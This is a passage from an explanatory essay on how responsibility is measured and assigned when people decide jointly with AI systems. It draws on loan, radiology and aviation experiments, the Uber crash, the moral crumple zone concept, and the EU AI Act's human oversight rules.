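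Douer and Meyer warn about rules that require "a human in the loop". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank can respond by having an officer sign each decision. If she relies largely on the software's recommendation, Douer and Meyer expect her share in the result to be minimal. They cite a more extreme example from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator alone in a room presses a button to authorise firing every time a light comes on, with no other information to go on.

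They warn that someone in that position may face legal liability or blame herself for a result she barely influenced. Observers may also blame her, since *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. They also warn that she may stop trying, or start interfering more than she should in order to feel useful. The experiments offer some support for the last possibility, since the weaker participants did intervene too much, but overconfidence explains that at least as well as a wish to be useful.

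Douer and Meyer suggest that designers calculate the person's share in advance and, where it is low, give her more meaningful duties or question whether she should be involved. The measure seems useful for diagnosis but would be counterproductive as a target, because the easiest way for a bank to raise an officer's share is to install worse software. A low share may just mean that the machine is good at the job. It becomes a problem when the bank tells customers, regulators or the officer herself that her review protects them.

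### One decision instead of an average

The figures so far are averages over many decisions. An officer with a share of 0.05 over a year may have been entirely responsible for the one loan that went wrong, if she overrode a correct recommendation. The formula cannot show this, because a single event has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. The averages also assume stable behaviour, so they can mislead if the officer is still learning or gets tired in the afternoon. Saad and Meyer, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the approach to decisions made under conditions that change over time.

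In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) replace the person's share of the outcome with two other measures for single events. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares what a rational person should believe given all the evidence with what she would believe from the machine alone and from her own observations alone. The closer the belief based on all the evidence is to the one based on her own observations, the larger her share. The second measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew.

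In one example, a warning system flags a problem that occurs in 20 per cent of cases. The probability that the problem is real would be 72 per cent based on the warning alone, and 1 per cent based on the person's own observation. Combining the two properly gives 8 per cent, so most of the relevant information came from her, and her share is 79 per cent. She ignores the warning, which turns out to have been correct.

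Her decision was still the right one. A missed problem costs 20 points, a false alarm costs 10, and a correct response earns 10. Acting on the warning had an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4 points, and ignoring it had an expected value of −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6. The reasonableness score is 1 for ignoring the warning and almost 0 for acting on it. A bank that disciplined her would be punishing a good decision that turned out badly, as it does in 8 per cent of such cases.

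Douer and Meyer suggest applying this to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. Its internal systems had issued a warning that nobody acted on, and the chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was reasonable depends partly on how many false alarms the systems produced and how well staff could detect fraud without them. Douer and Meyer do not give those figures, so the question remains open.

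The reasonableness score also has the technical weakness that it depends on the units used to measure value. It is *e* raised to the value of the chosen action, divided by *e* raised to the value of the best one. Suppose approving a loan is worth €100 less to the bank than refusing it. If the bank counts in thousands of euros, approving scores about 0.90. If it counts in euros, the score is practically 0. The score ranks actions correctly in either case, but an investigator would have to defend the choice of scale to treat 0.90 as "90 per cent reasonable".

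### A small share and a serious fault

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties attached to a role. They say their model describes a person's involvement without prescribing what it should be. They hope it will help courts, which in some systems divide damages in proportion to each party's contribution. However, a share of causal responsibility should not be read directly as a share of damages. An officer with a share of 0.29 may have changed one decision in twenty, and the formula does not link that figure to 29 per cent of a loss.

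Failures to act are harder to measure. An officer who signs forty recommendations a day without opening a file has an average share of 0, the same as the dairy operator who rightly followed a superior system. The measures for single events do not help much, because they start from what she knew when she decided. She knew only the recommendation, so her share of the information is 0 and accepting it counts as reasonable. If an unopened link led to a forged payslip, most people would still say she was at fault, because it was her duty to look.

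An older model by Chockler and Halpern, as Douer and Meyer describe it, leads to the opposite conclusion. In this model, an action is pivotal if changing it would have changed the result. An agent's responsibility is 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's action pivotal. An officer with the final say is always pivotal, so *N* is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even if she has never disagreed with the software. Douer and Meyer object that the model is of little use for designing a system because it is deterministic and needs a known set of actions and a known result. But unlike the entropy measure, it accounts for her ability to refuse.

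Neither number reflects whether she had twelve minutes or twenty to use that power. One way to separate neglect from sensible deference is to compare her measured share with the theoretical share of a careful reviewer with the same documents and time. If both are near 0, she had little to add. If the careful reviewer's share would have been 30 per cent and hers is 0, either she did not look or she deferred too readily, and the bank would have to find out which.

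## Whom people hold accountable when a joint decision goes wrong

Suppose an audit finds that a bank's loan officer and its software have together been refusing qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Nobody can trace the pattern to a single step, because the software recommended the refusals and the officer signed them. The applicants, the managers and the officer herself will each decide who is responsible, probably without first working out how much she contributed to the refusals.

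Researchers have found some evidence that people blame the software when a joint decision goes wrong, and some that they blame the human instead. There are good reasons to expect either. Many people already distrust AI, and people whose work has gone wrong tend to put the fault elsewhere, which psychologists call the self-serving bias. But the software did what the bank set it up to do, while the officer could have said no.

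### Four experiments with imagined loan teams

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 native English speakers, recruited online, to imagine a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. Some read that the team paired a person with an AI system, and others that it paired a person with a colleague. Everyone then read that an internal investigation had found the team responsible for an error, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the person (either themselves or an employee they read about).

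| Study | Participants | Error | Who was judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 602 in both rows | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 65.59 | 51.42 | 14.17 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
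| 4 | 601 in both rows | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

In all six comparisons, the person received more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. The effect was about as large for a filing mistake as for falsified finances. (For the falsified finances, the article's text gives the score with an AI partner as 64.59, which would make the difference 13.17.)

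In Study 1, participants with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. They excused themselves less than they would have with a colleague, rather than taking the blame for the AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this effect is strong enough to overcome the self-serving bias, but Study 4 suggests that the two coexist. Whether their partner was a colleague or an AI system, participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave another employee in the same position, a gap about as large as the effect of the AI partner.

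Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. In Study 1, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a colleague. If answers were spread evenly along the whole slider, the standard deviation would be about 29, so many participants with an AI partner must have chosen points near the ends. Some apparently took nearly all of the responsibility and others almost none. One manager could therefore blame a real loan officer for everything while another blames only the software.

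The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the person and the software, so they could not assign any to the bank, the company that sold the software or the manager who installed it. A participant who blamed the bank and thought that software cannot be responsible for anything could only move the slider towards the person. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Consistent results across four studies make a chance finding unlikely, but all four used imagined errors at a bank, and the answers did not affect anyone's job.

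### Why the person receives more

Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is *perceived autonomy*, meaning how free each team member seems to have been to choose. People generally blame an employee less for carrying out an order than for acting on her own initiative. An AI system works within instructions, training data and restrictions that other people chose, so the human partner looks like the one who could have questioned or refused to go along with the decision.

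Participants in Study 2 also used sliders to compare the two members' autonomy. They rated the person's autonomy at 70 to 72 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI system and about 53 when it was a colleague. In the statistical analysis, having an AI partner raised the responsibility assigned to the person by about 12 points in total, and perceived autonomy accounted for 5 of them. The rest of the effect had another source or came from differences in autonomy that the sliders did not capture.

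The researchers tested two rival explanations and found support for neither. The first was that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth at work, so they claim ownership of mistakes to show that they still matter. In Study 3, people with an AI partner did not report significantly more threat than people with a colleague, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people see too little mind in an AI system to hold it responsible. Participants in Study 4 rated the AI system well below a colleague on abilities such as telling right from wrong, understanding feelings and making plans, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

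The case against the first rival explanation is fairly good. The comparison between autonomy and mind is less fair because the two were measured differently. Participants in Study 2 divided the responsibility first and then rated autonomy on the same kind of slider, so those who had just assigned most of the responsibility to the person may have rated her as more autonomous to be consistent. Participants in Study 4 rated only the partner's mind, on an ordinary seven-point scale. These differences would probably have made the autonomy ratings track responsibility more closely even if mind and autonomy mattered equally.

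A stronger test would change only the AI system's freedom. Some participants would read that it could set its own lending criteria, and others that it applied fixed rules. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that the effect could reverse if the AI system had broad authority or if the person had to follow a strict procedure. On their account, people should also blame the officer less if the bank took away her power to reject recommendations.

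### Evidence that AI lowers responsibility

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from people doing actual tasks, but it is less direct. In Douer and Meyer's simulated factory, inspectors with a more accurate classification system rated their own contribution lower and agreed less that a human using the system remained responsible for the work. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, people did not instinctively feel that they had caused what a computer did at their command. Neither experiment had participants judge who should answer for a harmful error.

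*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports an experiment that was closer to ordinary work with AI. Participants programmed with an AI assistant, either alone or with a human partner, and rated how responsible they felt for understanding the assistant's suggestions before using them. The ratings were highest when two people shared one assistant. Pairs also used a smaller proportion of AI-generated code. Participants said they were more careful because a partner could see what they were doing, which is the kind of social pressure the screen cues described earlier are meant to create.

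This comparison shows the effect of adding a human partner, but it does not show whether an AI assistant lowers responsibility. Participants did report feeling less responsible in later tasks than in earlier ones, but they may have grown used to accepting suggestions or may equally have been tired or bored. If the effect of a partner carries over to the bank, an officer who reviews files alone may feel less obliged to understand a recommendation than two officers who discuss it.

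People's beliefs about AI also seem to affect whom they blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, had 48 people read about a human analyst who worked with an AI system. Participants who believed more strongly that automation works perfectly blamed the analyst less and the AI system more. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI also blamed the system more, but only after an error.

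Participants who believed in perfect automation blamed the machine, perhaps because they thought an analyst was entitled to rely on a system that ought to work. However, the sample was very small, and the researchers measured these beliefs without changing them, so some other difference between participants could explain the pattern.

### A colleague who used ChatGPT

The officer's co-workers may judge her for how she uses AI long before an auditor does. Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, asked business students in Singapore to imagine preparing a presentation from a spreadsheet supplied by a colleague named Alex. Some read that Alex had relied on ChatGPT for help with the calculations, and others that he had relied on a friend. Half of the students received a correct spreadsheet, and the other half received one with misspelled months, unrealistic values and faulty sums. They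 all had to calculate financial ratios from it, so those with the bad spreadsheet ran into its errors themselves.

The 341 students in Magni and Tang's analysis rated Alex's responsibility at 5.20 when he had used ChatGPT and 4.87 when a friend had helped, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. This supported one of the paper's two opposing hypotheses, that Alex would seem more responsible with ChatGPT because everyone knows that chatbots make things up and that their users have to check. The other hypothesis was that he would seem less responsible because ChatGPT had done part of the work.

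This result strengthens Nyilasy and colleagues' case because the students rated Alex's responsibility on its own. They could give him more without giving ChatGPT less, so the finding cannot be a side effect of using a single slider that trades one's responsibility against the other's.

Magni and Tang also conclude that using AI increases the penalty for poor work, but their evidence for this is weaker. The students' overall evaluation of Alex was almost unrelated to whether he had used ChatGPT (r = −.05). Students who held Alex more responsible did penalize him more for a bad spreadsheet, but the study did not manipulate how responsible they held him, and harsh markers may simply be more inclined both to hold him responsible and to penalize him. The safer conclusion is that people expect a little more of a colleague who uses AI.

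### Radiologists before mock jurors

Jurors have to decide whether a particular professional did her job properly, and they usually know more about what happened than the participants in the loan experiments did. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects that decision with more than 1,300 members of the public, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Each participant read about two lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient later died. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI system had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong. For the brain case, Brown University gives these results:

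| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI system also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI system also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI system found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every case. It helped the radiologist's defence slightly if the AI had missed the bleed too, and hurt it if the AI had caught it. Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as something like magic that is always right, so a radiologist who disagrees with it looks careless. He reports that people had more sympathy for such a radiologist once they knew that the system makes errors.

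Belief in perfect automation could therefore reduce or increase the blame placed on the same person. In the experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues, it was associated with less blame for the human analyst. If Bernstein is right, it increases the blame for a radiologist who overrules a correct warning. The two results are consistent if people are more willing to excuse someone for following a machine they consider flawless than for ignoring it.

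In a second experiment by the same team, described in the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read a version of the brain case in which the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one workflow, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the result.

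Of the 142 jurors told that the radiologist read the scan once, 106 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 per cent) told that the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the figure calculated from the published counts is 41 per cent.

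The researchers changed two things at once. The radiologist who read the scan twice had looked at it more often and had also formed a view before seeing the AI result. Jurors might have been impressed by her diligence, her independence or both. A third version, in which she read the scan twice but saw the AI result before each reading, would separate these effects. The answer would also help hospitals, because a second reading takes time. Bernstein told the US health-care publication AJMC (2026) that practices would have to weigh longer reading times against lower liability.

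The experiment gives the loan officer another reason to record her own view before the recommendation appears. It does not show that doing so would improve her decisions, because the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same harm under both procedures.

The penalty for disagreement also gives radiologists a reason to accept doubtful warnings. Following a false alarm means an unnecessary scan and some anxious days for the patient, but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who overrules a correct warning could end up in court, with the machine's result as evidence against her. If the second mistake is nine times as bad for her as the first, then by the formula given earlier for overriding a recommendation, she should overrule a warning only when she is more than 90 per cent sure it is wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, makes the same general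 point in Penn State's account and adds that patients and everyone who pays for health care bear the cost.

### When the machine backs the doctor

The missed bleeds all involve a wrong diagnosis, but when choosing a treatment, a doctor may have two defensible options. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed AI advice to give non-standard care could be sued. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version.

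Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The case involved a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Their average ratings are easiest to interpret when grouped by the dose that the patient received:

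| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Each group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI system had recommended it, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. Among US adults, the system's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 0.42 points. German physicians were especially critical of a colleague who gave an unusual dose against the system's advice, but hardly minded when the system had suggested that dose.

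Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not keep doctors from using AI. Their results support this, though the safest course for the doctor is usually to agree with the AI. The differences are modest, and even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale, so most people did not regard overruling an AI system as reckless in itself.

### Compared with whom?

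Much of the conflict between the two sets of findings may come from differences in what researchers compared. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and a human colleague can carry a large share of the blame. They did not include a person working alone, who would presumably have received almost all of it. If so, the same AI system would reduce the responsibility of someone who had worked alone and increase that of someone whose human colleague it replaced. The loan officer used to assess applications alone, so the software may reduce the blame she receives even if every result from the four loan studies is correct.

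The radiology experiment did include a professional working without AI, and it showed that using AI could either reduce or increase the blame placed on the human. Jurors were somewhat more lenient than they were toward the professional without AI when the AI had made the same mistake, and much harsher when it had not.

Participants in the loan studies assigned responsibility for harm, whereas Douer and Meyer's inspectors mainly rated how much they had relied on the system. Those ratings are weak evidence of how accountable the inspectors felt.

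Whether people judge themselves or someone else does not explain the difference. In Study 4, which tested this directly, having an AI partner added about 10 points in one case and 9 in the other. People are more lenient towards themselves with either kind of partner.

The evidence for higher responsibility comes from imagined cases, while most of the evidence for lower responsibility comes from real tasks. This difference in setting may matter, because accepting responsibility on a slider has no consequences, whereas an officer who faces dismissal has a strong motive to blame the software. But the experiments also asked different questions, so it is not yet clear how much of the difference in results comes from the setting. A useful experiment would have people make real decisions with an AI system or a human partner, show them a costly error, and ask them to divide an actual loss of pay.

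Blame probably also depends on how clearly people can see the cause of the error. The loan vignettes did not specify the cause, while the jurors knew exactly what the radiologist had missed. Neither set of experiments included a machine fault that the person could not have detected, such as a corrupted database behind a normal-looking risk score. People would probably be most willing to excuse the person in such a case.

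Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people think harder about roles and constraints when an AI system is a team member, and may simply blame it when it is a separate tool. They could not test this, because all their AI conditions described a team. In Magni and Tang's experiment, ChatGPT only helped Alex with a spreadsheet, and people still held him more responsible when he used it. The effect evidently does not require calling the system a teammate, although doing so might make it larger. Tong, Marx and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment on joint errors that would vary how the person and the AI system collaborate (*Bridging the AI Accountability Gap*).

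### The moral crumple zone

None of these experiments establishes how much blame the person deserved. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examines cases in which the person gets too much. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the failure appears to be the person's fault.

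Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a related reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which turned the fault into an accident. Early news reports blamed human error, but Elish points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to save time and money when testing valves. Other people had also decided what information the operators could see.

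Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. She points out that under the rules regulators use to certify autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, however unprepared they are. If the handover itself then leads to an accident, the crew is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

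Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. The display showed that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians repeated it. Newspapers reported a computer error, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests three reasons the technicians avoided blame: they could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, it had plainly failed to work as designed, and investigators had already spent months on the causes by the time the public heard of the accidents. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the first days after a dramatic accident, when the press needs an explanation and the operator is the most visible person involved.

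Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. The loan experiments are compatible with her argument, since participants held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI. They do not confirm it, because participants had no information about how much control the human had. To confirm it, researchers would need to measure control independently, for example with the calculated causal share, and find that blame stayed high when the human's share was low.

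### The Uber crash

Elish applied her concept to a then-recent accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a collision was imminent, and relied on the driver to act instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The driver was looking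 down at her mobile phone until about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The company had also made her job harder. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division. The NTSB found that Uber had not done enough to supervise its drivers or to counter *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

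In its formal statement of cause, the NTSB put the driver's failure to monitor the road first. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

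Half of Elish's concept fits this outcome well. Uber chose to switch off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking and to put only one person in the car, yet only the driver was convicted. The first public statements also fit Elish's description. Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that the driver might face charges. The NTSB took another 20 months to set out the company's failings. This added information did not shift the criminal blame, although more information apparently had shifted blame in the Therac-25 case.

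The concept also holds that the person had little control, which fits this case less well. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This driver had put the phone in position at the start of the trip, and the NTSB found her distracted throughout, so her attention had not lapsed after hours of careful monitoring. The technicians who operated the Therac-25 had no such opportunity to prevent harm.

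Her control was limited in a different way, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Uber had her do this alone, without the warning and braking systems that might have made up for a lapse. She was at fault for looking away, but Uber was also at fault for a design in which one person looking away could kill someone. The blame she received was therefore incomplete, and blaming an operator, even one who was negligent, can shield the organisation that made the negligence so dangerous.

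## Matching duties, powers and time

An organisation that wants better checking than Uber got from its safety driver can put more pressure on its reviewers, or it can change their work so that they have the power, information and time their duties require. Pressure costs less, and researchers have tested it more often.

### Does accountability make people check?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The loan officer makes an *omission error* if she misses a forged payslip because the bank's software didn't flag it. She makes a *commission error* if she refuses a loan because the software misread the applicant's income, even though the payslip shows the correct figure.

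*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to watch gauges and press buttons when certain events occurred, and half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, and students with it missed 2.44. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenter had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid might not be.

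Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (r = .44) and more commission errors (r = .66). They reported this after the flights, so relying on the aid may have caused the feeling rather than the reverse.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability to other people reduces these errors. Participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The loan officer instead answers every day for the number of decisions she signs. If the finding applies to her, more accountability will help only if it concerns how well she decides.

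*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link among students and commercial pilots. Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable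 and to check, so the link does not show that managers can increase checking by demanding accountability. Pilots already answer for the safety of every flight, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. The loan officer, who signs every decision, may resemble the pilots more than the students.

### An experiment with an AI partner

People supervised a machine in those experiments, but the 40 participants in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) worked alongside an AI agent as a partner. Wilkins's master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), gives details of what appears to be the same experiment.

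Each participant played a 16-minute game in which they and the agent ran separate hospitals. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. The hospitals were busy at different times, and participants could give staff to the agent, which shared its own about as generously as they did. Half of the participants read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that a faulty hard drive had stopped the computer from collecting data.

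| Average result | Expected an interview | Expected no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (7-point scale) | 5.55 | 5.95 |
| Mental demand (0–7) | 3.85 | 3.75 |

Participants who expected an interview gave away more staff. They treated three fewer patients themselves, while the agent treated almost five more. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, so accountability changed how participants divided their effort without clearly improving the joint result. León and colleagues also found that accountable participants took longer to decide.

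Participants had instructions to treat as many patients as possible, but they also saw a separate score for each hospital. Those who expected an interview may have concluded that an expert would want them to help both hospitals. This would be a form of the conformity Tetlock and his colleagues described.

The groups in the experiment differed both in whether they expected to justify themselves and in whether they thought the computer was recording them, so either belief could explain the sharing. The question about feeling prepared was also a poor check on accountability, because someone who takes an interview seriously may feel less ready for it. The similar mental demand across groups does not show that accountability is free of strain, since each group had only 20 people and the task was manageable.

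### When pressure only adds strain

Accountability can improve a decision only if the person can do something useful with the extra effort it prompts. The accountable participants in the hospital game took more time, but the loan officer has only twelve minutes per file. If the bank warns her that it will question her about bad loans and changes nothing else, she can stay late or spend part of the twelve minutes writing reasons that will look good when she is questioned.

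More effort also achieves little when she has nothing to check a result against, as with the risk score. Other reviewers can see that a result is wrong but lack the power to change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Holding these advisers accountable for wrong categories would have added to their worries without giving them a way to correct the mistakes.

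Pressure can make decisions worse if the audience wants the wrong thing. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences sometimes leads people to worse decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, which compared welfare claims with tax records between 2016 and 2019, employees were in effect accountable for speed. They were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded them for the volume of notices, and many processed the notices without proper review.

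These conclusions rest on reasoning and cases. None of the accountability experiments tested them directly by giving people a duty they could not fulfil and then measuring their strain.

### Marking who decides and who answers

An organisation can instead start with the work and assign responsibility step by step. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) propose marking two kinds of point in a system description. A *decision point* is where an agent has a choice of actions, and a *responsibility point* is where an agent identifies the consequences of its decisions. Ordinary function allocation records who performs a step, but not whether they had a choice or could identify the consequences.

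In the bank example, one decision point comes months before the officer sees an application, when someone sets the risk score at which the software starts recommending refusal. That score affects every applicant, but the officer may not know who set it or why. Her own decision point comes when she accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. It has no matching responsibility point if she never learns what happened to the loans. The bank could create one by sending her the repayment records of the loans she approved, although it would have no such records for the people she refused.

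A role-level accountability contract puts the assignments in writing. *Role-Level Accountability Contract*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, makes everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use, accountable for its outcome within their own role. CSIRO warns that these contracts can be complex and can discourage employees from contributing beyond their listed duties. It cites as existing examples a government template for sharing data and several companies' terms of service, licences and evaluation agreements. These mostly regulate what someone may do with data or a product, so they are weak evidence that a contract would help an employee who checks an AI system's work.

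A contract that listed only the loan officer's duties would simply put her mismatches in writing. To be useful to her, it would also have to state what the bank owes each person in return. One possible version is:

| Step | Who has the choice | Who answers for it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the income and debts from the documents | Data team, which chose and tested the software | Data team | Regular samples to compare with the documents |
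| Estimate the risk | Credit risk team, which built the model | Credit risk team | Repayment records and officers' reports of odd scores |
| Recommend approval or refusal | Head of lending, who sets the cut-off score | Head of lending | Error and complaint figures for different groups of applicants |
| Accept, change or reject the recommendation | Officer | Officer | The documents, enough time, and freedom to reject without a penalty |
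| Sign the decision | Officer | Officer, for the checks that the contract lists | The right to return a file unsigned |
| Explain the decision | Officer | Officer | The main grounds for it |

The officer now answers for three steps instead of six, and she has a real choice in each. But dividing responsibility this way creates a different risk. The data team could test its samples properly and the officer could complete every check on her list, yet the bank could still refuse a sound applicant because of an error that neither was assigned to catch. The contract therefore needs to name someone, perhaps the head of lending, who answers for the whole process, and to specify who compares the income figure with the payslip in each file.

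None of this gives the officer more time. For that, the bank would need to limit her caseload to 24 decisions in an eight-hour day, at twenty minutes per file. It would also have to decide what happens to the other 16 applications. It could give them to a second officer, let them wait, or, if the law allows it, issue automated decisions and disclose that they are automated. If the 16 files stay in the officer's queue, she will probably feel obliged to sign them despite the limit.

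The limit would also have to hold as the system expands. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes how an organisation can keep a reviewer formally assigned to a system after it has grown beyond what she can examine. With a fixed limit, a bank that doubled its applications would have to hire more officers or admit that nobody was reviewing some of them. A simple count would still give a seasonal worker's file the same weight as a civil servant's, so the limit should fall when the software passes on a larger share of difficult cases.

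### What the EU AI Act requires

A bank could adopt these methods voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will make some of the conditions they depend on compulsory for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses whether an individual is creditworthy.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the bank, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

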